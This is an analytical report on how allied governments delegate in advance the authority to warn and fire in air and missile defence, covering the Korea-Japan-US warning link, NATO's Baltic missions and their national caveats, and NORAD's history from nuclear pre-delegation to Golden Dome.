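In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant. Washington treated this as a leak and told Seoul in early April that it would restrict satellite-derived intelligence on North Korea (Teo, *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*, 2026). In June, at American request, South Korea's National Intelligence Service did not attend a three-way meeting on North Korean cyber threats. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs conceded in October that the restrictions covered some defence intelligence but denied that they had affected readiness (Park, *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift*, 2026).

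The United States appears to have kept sharing missile data with South Korea despite the quarrel. Kim (2026), in *U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked*, reported that Washington was sharing nothing else. South Korea's intelligence service denied this and said cooperation continued in several other fields as well as missiles (The Korea Times, *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles*, 2026). Both accounts therefore indicate that missile data were still being shared. Some caution is needed, because early-warning satellites supply part of the American data and Washington has not published the terms of its restrictions. Oh (2026), in *South Korean officials can’t agree on why US curbed intel sharing*, reported that officials in Seoul still disagreed in late October about the cause and seriousness of the rift.

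All three leaders who met at Camp David had left office by the spring of 2025. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted in 2023 that a permanent mechanism would better withstand changes of leadership, and so far he has been right. The three states held the Freedom Edge exercise again in September 2025. In July 2026 their military chiefs agreed to continue the exercise, and the South Korean and Japanese chiefs agreed to strengthen intelligence sharing (Hwang, 2026, *South Korea, US, Japan military chiefs agree to deepen security cooperation*).

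The United States has been the least steady of the three partners. In August 2026 President Trump cut short a large exercise with South Korea and praised his relationship with Kim Jong Un. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, then called cooperation with the United States and South Korea "critical" (CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026)). Seoul nevertheless confirmed that month that the next Freedom Edge would begin on 7 September. The weak point used to be the relationship between Seoul and Tokyo, but in 2026 the strain was between each of them and the United States, which relays their data.

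### Whether a warning commits anyone

On paper, the link does not commit any of the three governments to act. In the White House's *Commitment to Consult* (2023), issued at Camp David, they promised to confer on common threats but kept "the freedom to take all appropriate actions" in their own interests, and said the promise was not meant to create legal rights or obligations. Yang calls it merely a political promise in *Is It Now an Alliance with Japan?*. Sharing data on one enemy has not obliged South Korea to fight others either, and in August 2026 Trump was berating it for failing to help against Iran.

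The stronger argument that sharing warnings could entrap South Korea is based on how useful its data would be. Suppose that North Korea fires at an American base in Japan. South Korean radars track the missile's climb while it is still below the horizon of a Japanese destroyer, and the ship uses the warning to point its own radar. If that saves one minute, it adds more than a fifth to the 4.6 minutes that the illustrative figures left for a decision at 1,300 km. North Korea would therefore have a reason to destroy the South Korean radars before launching, even if South Korea had not fired or authorised anything.

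How much danger the link adds depends on the kind of war. South Korea is North Korea's nearest enemy and hosts American troops with their own sensors, so its radars would be targets in a general attack with or without the link. Japan, which also hosts American bases, is in a similar position. American satellites would detect a launch anyway, and South Korea would add a more precise track of the missile's path. The added risk is greatest in a limited conflict, such as one in which North Korea fires a missile at the American island of Guam while Seoul is trying to stay out.

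In such a crisis Seoul could switch off its feed, since the 2014 arrangement is not binding and the later promises preserve its freedom of action. But that would deprive an ally under fire of warning, and the events of 2026 suggest that Washington might withhold intelligence in return. The link also runs around the clock, so sharing would continue unless Seoul stopped it, whereas under the 2014 arrangement South Korea had to act each time it wanted to share.

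## Authority to fire delegated in advance within NATO

The United States, Japan and South Korea share warnings, but each decides for itself whether to shoot. NATO members go further by placing fighters and missile batteries under one commander, who can order them to fire within rules that the member governments have agreed. In 2026 pilots under that commander shot down drones over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It is hard to establish whose permission they needed, because NATO keeps its rules of engagement secret, and ministers, officials and analysts have given different accounts of the chain of command.

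### From the Council to the cockpit

Under the policy that defence ministers endorsed in February 2025, "national authority to defend Allies is assigned to NATO on a permanent basis" (NATO, 2025). National jets, radars and batteries on air defence duty therefore work within a NATO command structure at all times, in peacetime as well as in war.

Over the Baltic states, authority passes down that structure in five steps:

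1. The North Atlantic Council unanimously agrees the rules of engagement. Each mission has its own, and NATO keeps them secret so that adversaries have to guess, as Jozwiak (2025), in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*, explains.
2. SACEUR, since July 2025 the American general Alexus Grynkewich, runs the mission within those rules and delegates authority to the commanders below him.
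3. Allied Air Command, NATO's air headquarters at Ramstein, directs the air forces on his behalf.
4. The air operations centre at Uedem orders jets into the air and passes authority to their crews.
5. The pilot, or the crew of a ground battery, identifies the target and fires or holds fire.

NATO calls this division of labour "centralised control" and "decentralised execution". Senior headquarters set the direction and allocate the forces, and the people closest to the target act. Allied Air Command also trains jets and batteries to work together. On 27 May 2026 it led a counter-drone exercise over Lithuania and Latvia with Romanian and Portuguese F-16s, Lithuanian and Spanish ground-based systems and a Romanian Patriot battery (Chomsky, 2026, *NATO Allied Air Command leads counter-drone training over Baltics*).

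The word "authority" in the 2025 policy probably covers less than it seems to. Member states own most of the jets and batteries and lend them to NATO, and the policy does not mention rules of engagement or national caveats. A government can put a squadron under NATO's direction, letting staff at Uedem decide when the jets take off and which object they approach, and still require its own minister to approve the release of a missile. According to Jozwiak, some countries let SACEUR or his commanders make that decision, while others keep it for themselves.

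NATO defines its airspace as the air above members' land and territorial waters, and its forces may operate beyond it only where the Council has agreed. SACEUR therefore could not use this chain of command to have a drone shot down over Ukraine without prior Council agreement, which Rutte found lacking in December 2026.

### Policing, air defence and missile defence

How much authority a commander needs in advance depends on the mission. NATO distinguishes three that bear on the Baltic dispute.

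| | Air policing | Air defence | Ballistic missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preserve the integrity of members' airspace in peacetime | Stop aircraft, drones and missiles that threaten members | Protect European members' people, territory and forces from ballistic missiles |
| Means | Fighters on standby | Fighters, ground batteries and ships | Land-based and ship-based interceptors |
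| Usual response | Identify and escort | Escort, or fire at a threat | Fire |
| Place of force | Last resort | Available once the crew has identified a threat | The only way to stop the missile in flight |

NATO polices its airspace whether or not it sees a threat. Pilots rely mainly on their presence to show intruders that they have been noticed. Estonian World's *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets* describes the Baltic patrols as a peacetime operation whose pilots use armed force only in extreme circumstances. *NATO's MIGraine* (2025), a commentary from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn, reports that in 2005 a Russian Su-27 strayed over Lithuania for about 40 minutes, ran out of fuel and crashed near Kaunas. NATO's interceptors took off only after the crash, so delegating authority to their pilots would not have helped.

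Aircraft cannot escort a ballistic missile, and the allies agreed in 2012 that a commander would give the order to launch interceptors. NATO used that kind of authority against the missiles fired towards Turkey in March 2026.

Most of the argument about NATO's chain of command since 2025 has been about aircraft and drones, because a government can plausibly say that it wants to be asked before NATO fires on them. The intruder may only be lost, and there is often time to call.

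### Caveats about proof and caveats about permission

Allies can differ on how certain a crew must be before it fires. Tidey, in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*, gives the example of one ally that allows its forces to shoot on radar readings and another that first requires visual confirmation. If fighters from both met the same drone at night, in cloud, the first country's pilot could fire as soon as the radar track satisfied the rules, while the second country's pilot would have to close in and look. If that took five minutes, a drone flying at 180 km/h would travel another 15 km, perhaps from open fields to the edge of a town. In thick cloud, the second pilot might never get a clear view.

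A caveat of that kind delays the shot but leaves the decision to the pilot. Other caveats reserve the decision for someone in the pilot's home country, and only these reintroduce consultation in the minutes before a shot. In Jozwiak's hypothetical case of Italian jets asked to shoot down drones over Poland, "someone in Rome must give the green light". Depending on the agreement, that could be a military chief, the defence minister or the prime minister.

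Pilots who don't have to call home for permission to fire must still identify their target. Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, recommended his country's model to other allies in October 2025 because it is "the mandate of the pilot" to decide whether to fire. Thirteen months later, a Swedish pilot over Poland had clearance but could not identify his target.

By autumn 2025 SACEUR was pressing allies to loosen these limits, though the public knows of his request mainly from what others have said about it. At a defence ministers' meeting on 15 October 2025, the Dutch minister said his country supported SACEUR's efforts to harmonise the rules. Earlier that week the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, had argued that the more caveats on fighter jets, "the harder it is for SACEUR to respond immediately". Tidey reports that most allies at the meeting favoured fewer caveats in northern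 and eastern Europe.

Harmonising the rules would not necessarily make them more flexible. If all allies required visual confirmation, SACEUR would have a single rule that slowed engagement. Engagement would be faster only if the strict allies, whose governments have the most doubts, loosened their rules. Rutte and NATO officials also disagreed somewhat about how much harm the caveats were doing. He said they were "holding us back", while the officials maintained that they had not been a problem when drones entered Poland the month before.

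NATO leaders had discussed the same complaint, then about troops in Afghanistan, at their 2006 Riga summit, but little came of it. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Tidey that governments hold on to caveats because the decision concerns their own citizens killing or dying in NATO's name. He thought the danger in the east gave allies a better chance of progress than before, but called the idea that caveats would disappear "far-fetched".

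### Twelve minutes over the Gulf of Finland

An incident on 19 September 2025 made the question of authority to fire public. Three Russian MiG-31s flew up to 10 km into Estonian airspace and stayed for 12 minutes, according to *Russian fighter jets in Estonian airspace*, an analysis by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. Most of the 44 Russian violations Estonia counted between 2014 and 2022 had lasted less than a minute. Finnish F/A-18s met the MiGs before they entered, Italian F-35s from the Baltic mission took over, and Swedish Gripens followed them to the Kaliningrad border. Russia denied that its aircraft had crossed any border.

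Nobody fired. Three accounts of who could have ordered a shot then competed.

At a press conference on 23 September, NATO Secretary General Rutte said that SACEUR "has all the authorities he needs in a trickle-down way", so that commanders on the ground could take "the ultimate decision" if necessary. He said commanders decide in real time whether to fire, based on intelligence about the intruder's intent, its armament and the risk to allied forces, civilians or infrastructure. In this case they had judged that there was no immediate threat.

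Estonian ministers said more about NATO's readiness than about the chain of command. The defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the incident had shown a willingness to use force if necessary, and the foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that "NATO has reacted appropriately", according to MIA's *Estonia considers response to Russian jets appropriate* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *NATO was ready to 'use force' against Russia* also reported Pevkur's message. The willingness he described is compatible with almost any arrangement for approving the use of force.

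An ICDS commentary contradicted the impression Rutte gave, arguing that the government that supplied the weapon, whether a jet or a ground battery, still made the final decision on lethal force. On 19 September that would have been Italy. The author asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, would have made such a decision if the jets had been Hungarian. Hungary did have jets in the mission that month. OSW lists four Hungarian Gripens, alongside eight Spanish Eurofighters in Lithuania and the four Italian F-35s in Estonia, so three governments could each have attached their own conditions to one patrol.

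Rutte and ICDS may have been describing two parts of the same arrangement. SACEUR can hold the authority to order a shot while a government keeps the power to refuse it, in which case an Italian pilot would have needed both the order and Rome's consent. If Rome had consented in advance, the two accounts would not conflict. Rutte did not clear this up. He declined to comment when a reporter asked whether Poland had the right to shoot on its own or was bound by common rules of engagement. When another asked whether NATO would review those rules, he praised the pilots' response.

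ICDS probably described more accurately what would have happened if the MiGs had turned towards Tallinn. NATO officials anonymously told Jozwiak that week that clearance to fire was much easier to get for a drone than for a jet with a pilot, which implies that someone higher in the chain of command than the intercepting pilot had to give it. The Baltic governments also spent the following months trying to change the arrangement. But the evidence is indirect, and Italy's caveats are secret.

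Estonia's legal position was simpler but of little practical use. In an interview in Baltic News' *Former US Army Europe chief*, a former commander of US Army Europe argued that Estonia did not need anyone's permission to defend itself. Romania can act on that right with its own F-16s, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighters and depend on others for the means to shoot down a MiG-31.

If a minister takes an illustrative three minutes to answer, the twelve minutes also left time for a telephone call to Rome. ICDS's objection was therefore about political will as much as time. A response that Estonia or Poland considered necessary might look like dangerous escalation to governments far from Russia. ICDS wanted the allies to agree a common playbook and then give the most exposed members "full authority" to execute it. This would allow quick decisions, but it would also let the governments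 with the strongest reasons to shoot commit other allies' aircraft and pilots, which is close to what critics of pre-delegation fear.

Even the consultation afterwards caused friction. Rutte publicly said Estonia's request for Article 4 talks was warranted, but Via Baltica's *Estonia* relays reports that he had argued with the Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, telling him that invoking the article too often would weaken the alliance. Poland had requested Article 4 talks less than two weeks earlier.

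### From air policing to air defence

At Ankara in July 2026, the Baltic governments got most of what they had asked for. The official texts on the change come mainly from those governments. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) presents the change as part of an update to NATO's Integrated Air and Missile Defence Plan. The update introduced "the possibility of active defensive operations", in which allies can intercept attacks with NATO's full air defence system. It also made Ämari, in Estonia, an official NATO operational air base.

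NATO's Baltic air defence mission began on 1 August, ending more than 22 years of air policing, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*. Turkish F-16s had just taken over from Portuguese jets at Ämari, and Italian Eurofighters relieved the French and Romanian detachments at Šiauliai, in Lithuania (Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, 2026). The ministry later explained that NATO had reclassified the patrol jets and integrated them into its wider air defence mission so that commanders could move forces more quickly to where they were needed (reported in Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August*, 2026).

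These texts describe the equipment and the purpose but not who may order a shot. For instance, the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Pevkur at meeting with Portuguese Defence Minister Melo* (2026) contrasts a mission of surveillance and response to violations with one that permits defensive operations, but gives no further detail.

The claim that authority to fire moved comes from ministers and the press. Großwald, a defence newsletter drawing on Baltic media and Reuters, reported that this authority had shifted from national capitals to SACEUR's chain of command. Under the old mandate, it said, a shot was a national political decision made case by case above the pilot's level. Pevkur said that once the crew had identified a threat and ruled out harm to others, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

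He added an exception for national caveats. If Italy or Turkey lets SACEUR's chain decide, the change removes the need to call Rome or Ankara. If either still requires approval at home, its pilots face the same restriction as before, despite the mission's new name. The caveats on the jets that opened the mission are not public, and they can change every four months, when another air force takes over. A Baltic government could therefore see its protection slow down from one rotation to the next without any new decision by the Council.

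Air policing relies on fighters, whose pilots can fly alongside an intruder and look at it. Air defence also uses ground-based missile crews, who may see only a track on a screen. If a rule requires visual confirmation, these crews could have to wait for a jet or for a camera good enough to provide it.

The public accounts also do not make clear how far the new authority extends to crewed aircraft. Sytas reported for Reuters that Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said pilots would have a wider mandate that included destroying "objects that pose a threat". The Estonian defence ministry told the Czech news site Novinky that NATO would be able to shoot down Russian fighters over Estonia if necessary (*NATO může nad Estonskem sestřelovat ruské stíhačky, řeklo Novinkám tamní ministerstvo obrany*, 2026). Rutte and ICDS had differed on whether a pilot could do so without a further political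 decision. Turkey, whose jets went to Ämari, had shot down a Russian bomber near its own border in 2015, but that was a national decision carried out by its own air force.

Großwald's conclusion that the rules on the eastern flank "now assume engagement is the normal case" is too strong. The Turkish detachment's announced duties still included identification flights, and NATO's summary of its air defence work still covers monitoring air traffic and helping airliners that have lost radio contact. Between August and November, pilots under NATO command made one successful interception over the Baltic states and failed in another, while routine patrols continued.

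### The shots of 2026

The Baltic air policing mission first opened fire in the spring of 2026, after more than two decades of operation. It fired twice in three weeks, before the allies had agreed to change its mandate, and again in the autumn under the new mandate.

| Date and place | Who fired | Whose drone | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, Estonia | Romanian F-16 | Probably Ukrainian | Not named |
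| 8 June, Latvia | French Rafale | Suspected Ukrainian | NATO command, according to Latvia's defence minister |
| 15 September, Lithuania | Italian fighters | Probably Russian | Not named |
| 11 November, Lithuania | NATO fighters, unsuccessfully | Unknown, possibly Ukrainian | Not named |

The fullest account of the procedure, which concerns Estonia, is the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A first for the “Carpathian Vipers” Detachment* (2026). According to the ministry, two F-16s scrambled on orders from Uedem, and the pilots found and identified the target. They then completed the procedures for "engagement approval" and for limiting risk before one of them fired an air-to-air missile. The ministry does not say who gave the approval. It could have been an officer at Uedem, a more senior NATO commander or an official in Bucharest.

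*NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that the drone crossed from Russia at around noon and that the pilot shot it down at 12:14. The Estonian military had tracked it before it crossed. Hallam says the F-16 was on a training flight, while the Romanian ministry describes a scramble. Either way, there was time to consult. The Estonian military said the decision was meant to limit the effect on civilians and infrastructure.

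Kyiv apologised, and a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry called such incidents unintended and accused Russia of redirecting Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. The Estonian military reported heavy Russian jamming and false satellite-navigation signals at the time. Ukraine had been attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic, which its drones reach by flying close to the borders of several NATO members.

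The clearest public statement about authority comes from Latvia, whose defence minister said that NATO command had taken the decision to fire, according to Großwald. If so, the French government had either delegated the use of its jet against a drone or approved the shot alongside NATO's order. In that case, authority over drones had already shifted somewhat before the Ankara summit, and the leaders' July agreement may partly have generalised existing practice. After the shot, Rutte said that such incidents showed "Russia's dangerous and reckless actions", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *NATO confronts drone threats in Latvia as defence spending soars*, although officials suspected that the drone was Ukrainian.

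The shot on 15 September was the first under the new mandate and the first successful one over Lithuania. Daily Baltic reports that it took place over the district of Kaišiadorys, between Vilnius and Kaunas, and that the drone was probably Russian. Italy also supplied the jets in the MiG-31 incident, when no pilot fired, but the comparison is limited because firing on an unmanned drone is much easier to approve than firing on a crewed fighter. No official has said whether anyone contacted Rome before the shot.

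The November case shows that delegated authority achieves little when the other conditions for a shot are missing. At about 1.20 a.m. on 11 November the Lithuanian military detected a drone coming from Belarus, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). It entered Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland, came back and later left for Latvia. NATO pilots identified it near Kaunas but held fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed. One missile missed, and searchers found its remains in the Biržai district in northern Lithuania. The authorities lifted the nationwide alert at about 2.30 a.m.

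More than an hour passed between detection and the end of the alert, so there was time to call a minister. The drone's route still gives a reason to delegate. It passed between three allies' airspace, and if each ally had required its own approval, the pilots would have had to ask again at every border. A single chain of command avoids this. There were also many other objects to identify. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported four drones and dozens of suspected weather-balloon sightings moving from Belarus towards NATO's border that night.

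Delegation within NATO has so far moved the decision to fire from one person to another. People made all the decisions described here, and pilots identified the objects, waited when there were houses below and chose when to fire. An air-to-air missile steers itself towards its target after launch, but nothing in these accounts suggests that a machine selected a drone or released a weapon by itself.

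### Where the consultation went

The Council has never had a vote on individual shots, so it did not lose one at Ankara. Its members consult when they set up a mission and write the rules. They approved the Baltic patrols in 2004, extended them indefinitely in 2012 and changed their purpose in 2026. In that sense, the allies moved their joint consultation to the rule-writing stage long ago, and the summit was another occasion for it.

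Countries that lend jets may have given up the call their ministers used to receive before a shot. A minister in Rome or Paris, for example, may now hear of it afterwards. It is not known how many governments have done this. They did so voluntarily, and each can reclaim the call through a caveat or decline the next rotation. This makes the change fairly easy to reverse, at least between rotations, though it is harder to reverse during an incident.

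The host governments wanted the change. Estonia had pursued it since the MiG-31 incident, and all three Baltic states had long argued for an air defence mission. Debris from interceptions falls on their territory, and they would probably be the first to suffer from any Russian response. Their governments can also suffer politically when drones are not shot down. In May 2026 Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, dismissed her defence minister over the handling of stray drones, lost a coalition partner and resigned. Giving a NATO commander the authority to fire offers such governments protection and someone to share the blame. As Großwald notes, NATO's military command would now be responsible for a mistaken shot over Vilnius.

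The remaining allies have the least control over the decision. Portugal's fighters left Ämari at the end of July, so Portugal had no aircraft there to place a caveat on when the Italians fired in September. It had agreed to the mission in advance, under rules its voters cannot read, and could ask for talks under Article 4 after the drone came down.

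## Advance authority and Canadian consent in North American air defence

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers attacking American cities would have crossed Canada. American commanders wanted to destroy them as far north as possible, with nuclear weapons and without waiting for permission. Canada therefore had to consent in advance to an ally firing over its territory, nearly seventy years before NATO gave its Baltic patrols an air defence mission. Declassified papers show what authority the commanders had and much of what Ottawa agreed to, making this the earliest well-documented case of pre-delegation inside a joint command.

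### Eisenhower's authorisation

Until 1956 American forces needed the president's explicit permission to use any nuclear weapon. The change began with a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which advised President Eisenhower in February 1955 to make nuclear warheads the "major armament" of American air defence. Anti-aircraft weapons often missed fast, high-flying bombers, and a nuclear blast would make up for poor aim. The panel also wanted defenders to engage bombers as soon as they detected them, and doubted that they could get permission in time. It therefore called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

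Eisenhower approved the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" in April 1956. The first weapon built for the purpose, an air-to-air rocket called Genie, entered service on 1 January 1957. By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

General Earle Partridge, who became the first commander of the joint US-Canadian command, said in a September 1957 magazine interview that the president had approved the use of "any weapon at our disposal if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". Partridge expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off", but he did not need their approval to act.

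Separate rules determined which aircraft counted as hostile. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a heavily censored order from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), links the authorisation to a 1952 policy on engaging hostile aircraft and to detailed instructions from December 1956. Air defence officers who identified an aircraft as hostile under those rules could therefore make it a permitted target for nuclear weapons.

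The conditions for other uses of nuclear weapons were stricter. A commander could act alone only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a stand-in, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* (Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force). A February 1957 draft of this wider authorisation, reproduced by Wellerstein (2020) in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also required the commander to report any use to the president immediately. In a commentary on a later release of documents, the National Security Archive concluded that presidents accepted "almost automatic" nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

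Lack of time explains this delegation less well than it explains delegation in missile defence today. According to the headline of Partridge's interview, there would be two hours' warning of an attack. A bomber flying at, say, 800 km/h would cover 1,600 km in that time, and the president could have been reached by telephone. Advance authority allowed the defenders to fire their first shots farther from the cities and to keep fighting if an attack cut communications. Both are good military reasons, but they have more to do with effectiveness than with it being physically impossible to ask.

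### A joint command and its promise to consult

On 1 August 1957 Canada and the United States announced a joint headquarters for their air defences, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD). Prime Minister John Diefenbaker had approved it without discussion in cabinet or its defence committee, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*. Ministers did review the final text before the governments exchanged notes on 12 May 1958, but EBSCO's *Canada and the United States Create NORAD* doubts that Diefenbaker fully understood what he had agreed to.

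The reasoning in the notes resembles NATO's argument for settling permission in advance. Earlier arrangements had required national commanders to consult before putting their plans into effect. The Government of Canada's *Organization and Operation of the North American Air Defence Command (NORAD)* (1958), the published text of the agreement, calls this "inadequate in the face of a possible sudden attack". NORAD would instead follow a single plan that both governments had approved in peacetime.

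The agreement gave NORAD's commander "operational control", the power to direct the forces that each government had assigned to the command. The commander could send reinforcements across the border temporarily without asking either government, but national officers kept charge of discipline, administration and unit training. The commander answered to the military chiefs of both countries. The deputy had to come from the other country and took command whenever the commander was away.

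Canada got a promise of political consultation in exchange for speed. The notes say that integration "increases the importance of the fullest possible consultation" on all matters affecting the joint defence of North America, and that cooperation can work only if the governments consult "regularly and consistently". But this passage comes before the eleven numbered principles that govern the command, and none of them repeats it. The passage sets no deadline and names no decision, such as raising an alert, that requires prior consultation.

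### Nuclear weapons over Canada

Canadian officials had known for years that consultation might fail in an emergency. In May 1951 an American diplomat assured them that only the president could decide to use atomic weapons, according to a State Department record. That spring Ottawa was considering a "canopy" agreement on American bombers at bases in Canada. The University of Toronto's *The "Canopy" Agreement* reports that Ottawa recognised that an attack on the United States could lead to a nuclear strike from Goose Bay, in Labrador, with little or no consultation. Canadian diplomats tried to secure as much consultation as they could for other circumstances.

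Eisenhower's authorisation made the 1951 assurance out of date for air defence. Canadians could learn of the change from Partridge's interview, and in October 1958 the New York Times reported that the authority extended to NORAD. The Pentagon responded by tightening its ban on public comment.

Ottawa did give specific consent for American interceptors to carry nuclear weapons over Canada. Under an earlier agreement, they could carry Genie rockets there only during the two higher stages of air defence warning. NORAD's history of late 1959 describes a new agreement, in force for one year from 30 June, which dropped this condition and all geographical limits. Nuclear-armed American interceptors under NORAD's control could now enter Canada whenever NORAD's commander declared "Air Defense Readiness" or a higher state. The Canadian government thus gave its permission in advance and left the commander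 to decide when to use it. NORAD did not learn of the agreement until August, which suggests that diplomats had settled the terms without much involvement from its headquarters.

### October 1962

The crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba tested the promise to consult. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962 but did not inform Diefenbaker until 22 October, according to Valour Canada's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. That day Kennedy also announced a naval blockade of Cuba and put American forces on DEFCON 3. On this scale, 5 is normal, 1 means nuclear war is imminent, and at 3 the air force is ready to take off within 15 minutes.

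Kennedy asked Canada to follow. Diefenbaker supported him but first wanted to consult his cabinet and work through the United Nations, as the University of Regina's *John Diefenbaker and the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains. His proposal that independent UN inspectors survey the missile sites annoyed Kennedy, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *John Diefenbaker with John Kennedy*.

The defence minister, Douglas Harkness, asked Canadian units to go to the "Ready State", the Canadian equivalent of DEFCON 3, without waiting for the cabinet, which debated for two days whether to permit it. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Harkness argued that the nature of the crisis and Canada's membership of NATO and NORAD made the alert necessary. About half the ministers remained undecided. Legion Magazine adds that he kept the armed services cooperating in defiance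 of the prime minister. By 24 October, when the United States raised its alert again, Canadian units had been preparing without their government's formal approval.

The main failure of consent was inside the Canadian government, where Harkness, a minister, put Canadian forces on alert before his cabinet colleagues had agreed. NORAD's commander did not put them on alert, and the 1958 agreement did not oblige Harkness to do so. Canadian squadrons shared a headquarters and a war plan with American units that were already on alert, and Harkness used the alliance as an argument, but integration did not make the Canadian alert automatic. Time magazine complained that the 48-hour delay had exposed a "vital hole" in the joint defence, and that delay would not have occurred if Canadian forces had automatically followed the American alert.

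Washington's conduct was a separate failure, and the speed of bombers or missiles does not excuse it. Kennedy had six days to consult Ottawa but used them to reach a decision first. Diefenbaker took this as a personal slight, but he also had a reasonable complaint under the agreement, since a blockade that might start a nuclear war affected the joint defence of North America.

Nobody fired in North American airspace, so the episode tested an alert but not an engagement. If bombers had come over the Arctic during those two days, NORAD would have followed the plan approved in peacetime. If the 1959 terms still applied, the cabinet's debate would not have kept nuclear-armed American jets out of Canada. The integrated command could have acted before the Canadian government decided, but only because that government had agreed to the arrangement earlier.

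An exchange later that week shows that a government can also take back advance authority. American rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional warheads against aircraft from Cuba. NORAD's commander, General John Gerhart, reminded the US Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons in some cases, and asked whether the rules changed that authority. He warned that most units with Nike-Hercules, a ground-based anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs confirmed the restriction, but said nuclear weapons could be used if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. Gerhart formally answered to the Canadian chiefs too, but the National Security Archive describes the exchange only as a discussion among Americans.

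Canada gained more control over the nuclear weapons its own forces would fire. *The Missing Essential Part* (Maloney, 2014) explains that Canada had acquired nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles but had no agreement on access to the warheads. Diefenbaker's successor, Lester Pearson, concluded an agreement in August 1963. According to *Canada's H-Bombs*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past, the warheads stayed in American custody, and both countries had to agree before anyone used them. Pearson expected a hotline to Kennedy, so he evidently thought the leaders might have time to talk.

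### Shared warning, separate interception

Canada and the United States divided the work differently for ballistic missiles than they had for bombers. In August 2004 they agreed that NORAD could supply its missile warnings to the American commands responsible for missile defence. Talks on Canadian participation in that defence had begun in 2003 but failed, and in February 2005 Prime Minister Paul Martin declined to take part. Canada therefore helped provide warnings but had no role in interception.

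Glen VanHerck, a retired American general who headed both NORAD and US Northern Command until 2024, explained the procedure in Breaking Defense's *Canada is still interested in Golden Dome* (2026). If North Korea launched a missile, he would first have acted as NORAD's commander and assessed within minutes whether it threatened North America. To shoot it down, he would then "change hats" and act as head of Northern Command, which is purely American. For cruise missiles, NORAD handles both steps. The governments divided responsibility differently for threats at sea, and NORAD (2006) announced that it would begin maritime warning but leave the response to national commands.

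| Threat | Who warns | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and cruise missiles | NORAD | NORAD |
| Ballistic missiles | NORAD | US Northern Command |
| Ships | NORAD, under the 2006 agreement | Each country's own command |

Canadian officers may thus help determine that a ballistic missile is heading for Canada without having any say in whether an interceptor is fired at it. This split follows from Canada's refusal in 2005 and from American control of the interceptors, not from the missile's speed. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, which is long enough for a call to Ottawa, and the two countries could in any case agree on joint rules in advance.

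The arrangement carries less risk of entrapment for Canada than the warning link in Asia does for South Korea. A large missile attack on the United States would probably involve Canada regardless of what Canadian radars did. The more immediate danger is that American commanders, short of interceptors, would protect Chicago and leave Toronto undefended.

### Golden Dome

President Trump reopened the question on 20 May 2025, when he announced Golden Dome, a planned shield against ballastic, cruise and hypersonic missiles that would include interceptors in space. He said Canada had asked to take part, and later put the price of joining at $61 billion. On 15 July the Canadian defence minister, David McGuinty, said the government had removed all restrictions on the air and missile defence of Canada. The Ottawa Citizen's *Path cleared for Canada to take part in Trump's 'Golden Dome'* reports, citing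 defence sources, that American officials had learned that Martin's refusal no longer applied.

Canada could lift its refusal without joining. James Fergusson of the University of Manitoba told the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence on 9 October that McGuinty had not used the word "ballistic", which left the scope of the new policy unclear (*Evidence*, 2025). Two days earlier, Trump had announced that Canada and the United States were working together on Golden Dome. McGuinty defended the collaboration by saying that they would have "mere minutes" to respond to the latest missiles, according to Chase (2025), in *McGuinty defends Canada’s Golden Dome collaboration with U.S*. Such a short response time is a good reason to agree on rules in advance, but it leaves open who should write them.

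In February 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would be a willing participant if the project served its interests, and that in many scenarios it would. That month he also said Canada should build up its defence industry so it would never be "hostage to the decisions of others" on security, SpaceWar reported.

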